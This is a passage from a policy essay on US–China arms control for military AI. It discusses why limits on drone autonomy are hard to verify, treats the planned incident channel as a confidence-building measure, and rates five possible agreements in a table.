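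Conforming may be enough for a treaty. But Johnston's mechanism depends on disapproval from others whose opinion Beijing cares about, and in Geneva they have had little reason to single China out. In 1996 the other nuclear powers were ready to sign the test ban, so refusing would have exposed China to their disapproval. In November 2026 Russian and American objections shielded China from that pressure. If Johnston is right, the surest way to test China's stated support for a treaty would be for the United States to stop objecting.

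### A limit that software can undo

Unlike gas, crossbows and collisions, autonomy often leaves no evidence that the other side can recognise. For example, a drone might find a tank, send a picture to its operator and wait for approval. If a programmer changes one setting so that ten seconds of silence counts as approval, the drone becomes an autonomous weapon, though its airframe, camera and warhead stay the same. An inspector who had read its software would not know what the army installed later.

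*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) examines how hard it is to police limits on technology that has both military and civilian uses. Daley uses their work to compare missile silos with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or germ weapons inside factories full of trade secrets. Drone software is more like a fermenter, because civilian drones use programs similar to military ones to follow people and cars, and an army would be very reluctant to show a rival its targeting code.

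Proposals for verifying limits on AI mostly concern things that are easier to see than a weapon's software. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) is cautiously optimistic about checking the training of very large models, which needs huge data centres. A program that recognises tanks, however, can run on a small chip inside a drone. In a lecture in Beijing that Yang reported, Robin Geiss, the head of the UN's disarmament research institute, suggested a moratorium on crossing technical thresholds that scientists would define. Thresholds that concerned a weapon's software would also be hard to verify.

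An enemy could detect some breaches in battle. If an army jams every radio link and the drones still pick out new targets, the drones are probably selecting them without human control. This isn't certain, because operators now control some drones through a fibre-optic cable, which can't be jammed. The enemy would also discover the breach only after the war had begun.

Coe and Vaynman assume that arming takes a long time, so λ is small and the rival has a chance to react. If an army can switch its drones over in an afternoon, λ is close to 1, and the chance of detection drops out of their formula. The deal then holds only if S is at least G minus k. With the earlier numbers, S is 10 and G minus k is 29, so the deal would fail however good the monitoring was.

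G could be smaller, however, if the other army can also switch within hours, because cheating then gives only a brief advantage. If G fell to 8, the deal would hold again, because the net gain of 7 is less than 10. Restraint would then work as it did with gas, with both armies keeping the means to retaliate.

Using a new weapon well also takes more than software. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that AI's rapid progress matters less for such agreements than the much slower rate at which militaries absorb it. An army that had never trained with its drones in autonomous mode would gain less from switching them to it. A limit on such training would therefore be worth having, and satellites and spies could detect at least some breaches. Price and Tannenwald likewise found that the norm against gas was most effective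 in limiting military preparations.

### Talking instead of limiting

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 avoids these problems. Lonergan (2026) wrote *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* two weeks before the Shenzhen meeting. She points out that the planned talks and channel would not restrain either country's AI or change the balance between them, and that they have no means of enforcement or verification. She therefore thinks it is a mistake to judge them as arms control.

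She would judge them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that rivals take to be more open with each other and lower the risk of unintended war. Both governments see AI as a competition they must win and also as a source of danger, especially where it affects nuclear decisions. A measure that does not restrict their competition can therefore appeal to both. She looks to the Cold War for guidance but warns that today's politics and the nature of AI bring new difficulties and opportunities.

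Her classification is right, and it explains why some people who oppose limits support the idea. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* favours continuous dialogue because it would not constrain American companies. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical practice without a negotiated deal. Lawfare notes that such measures also appeal to American presidents because they do not need approval from Congress.

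The 1972 Cold War agreement included a procedure for complaints and also listed what captains must not do, so an American admiral could point to a rule that a Soviet ship had broken. The AI channel has no such rules yet, and neither government has published a definition of the incidents it is meant to cover.

Explanations will also be harder to check. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) describes a hypothetical collision between two countries' autonomous drone ships and suggests that talks could help each side tell an accident from an intended act. Radar would show which ship turned, but not whether a commander ordered the turn or a fault caused it. A government that rammed a ship on purpose could use a crisis channel to blame its software. A government's explanation would be credible only if it had a record of admitting faults it could have hidden. The channel could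 also go silent during a crisis, as China's other military contacts have.

### Five possible agreements

The ratings in the table are judgements. "Interests" means how well each government could expect to do under the agreement, and "verifiability" means how likely each is to notice a breach by the other in time to respond.

| Possible agreement | Shared norms | Interests | Verifiability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
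| Human control of nuclear use | Strong: both presidents have affirmed it | Strong: neither gains from a mistaken launch | Weak: command systems are secret |
| Notification of AI incidents | Moderate: both want to avoid accidents, but not to admit them | Moderate: useful in a crisis, embarrassing otherwise | Moderate: a rival may see the incident but not its cause |
| Ban on weapons that cannot be stopped or aimed | Strong on aiming, moderate on stopping | Strong on aiming, weak on stopping | Weak before use, moderate afterwards |
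| Limits on autonomous attacks on people | Strong on sparing civilians, weak on sparing soldiers | Weak to moderate | Weak |
| General ban on autonomous weapons | Weak: the traditions accept some defensive uses | Weak: both navies rely on automatic defences | Weak |

The nuclear agreement can survive weak verification because a government would gain so little by cheating. If it secretly let a computer launch its missiles, it would mainly endanger itself. Perry World House notes that governments have found this idea easy to disavow but have not yet made formal commitments, and it sees the larger danger in how military organisations use AI. An agreement that also covered early warning and the analysis a president sees would be more useful but harder to verify. CNAS recommends that experts from both governments work out what human control would mean in practice.

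The governments would find it easier to notify each other of incidents if they began with events the other side can already see, such as a drone boat striking a foreign ship. The sender would reveal little, and the receiver could check the message against its own radar data.

The proposed ban covers weapons that nobody can aim and weapons that nobody can stop. The first rule is easy to accept because armies have little use for such weapons, but the second is hard because they want drones that keep working after jamming has cut the link. One compromise would be to require every such weapon to shut down after a fixed time and outside a fixed area. The Pentagon's directive already contains a similar provision, and an enemy could check compliance by recovering enough drones.

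A general ban has the clearest wording, which is an advantage by Schelling's argument. But neither the American nor the Chinese navy would sail without its automatic defences against missiles. The kings who ignored the crossbow ban had a similar reason.

A limit on autonomous attacks on people would also be simple, because a rule that allows attacks on vehicles and ships but not people differs in kind from the alternatives. The two sides would still have to decide whether the rule protects the crew inside a tank. They would also give up a weapon that both armies might want badly in a fight over Taiwan, where defenders would face soldiers coming ashore and attackers would face infantry in towns. Outsiders could seldom tell from a soldier's body whether a person had approved the strike. A limit on training drones to hunt individuals would be only slightly easier to observe, because armies can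 do that training in simulators.
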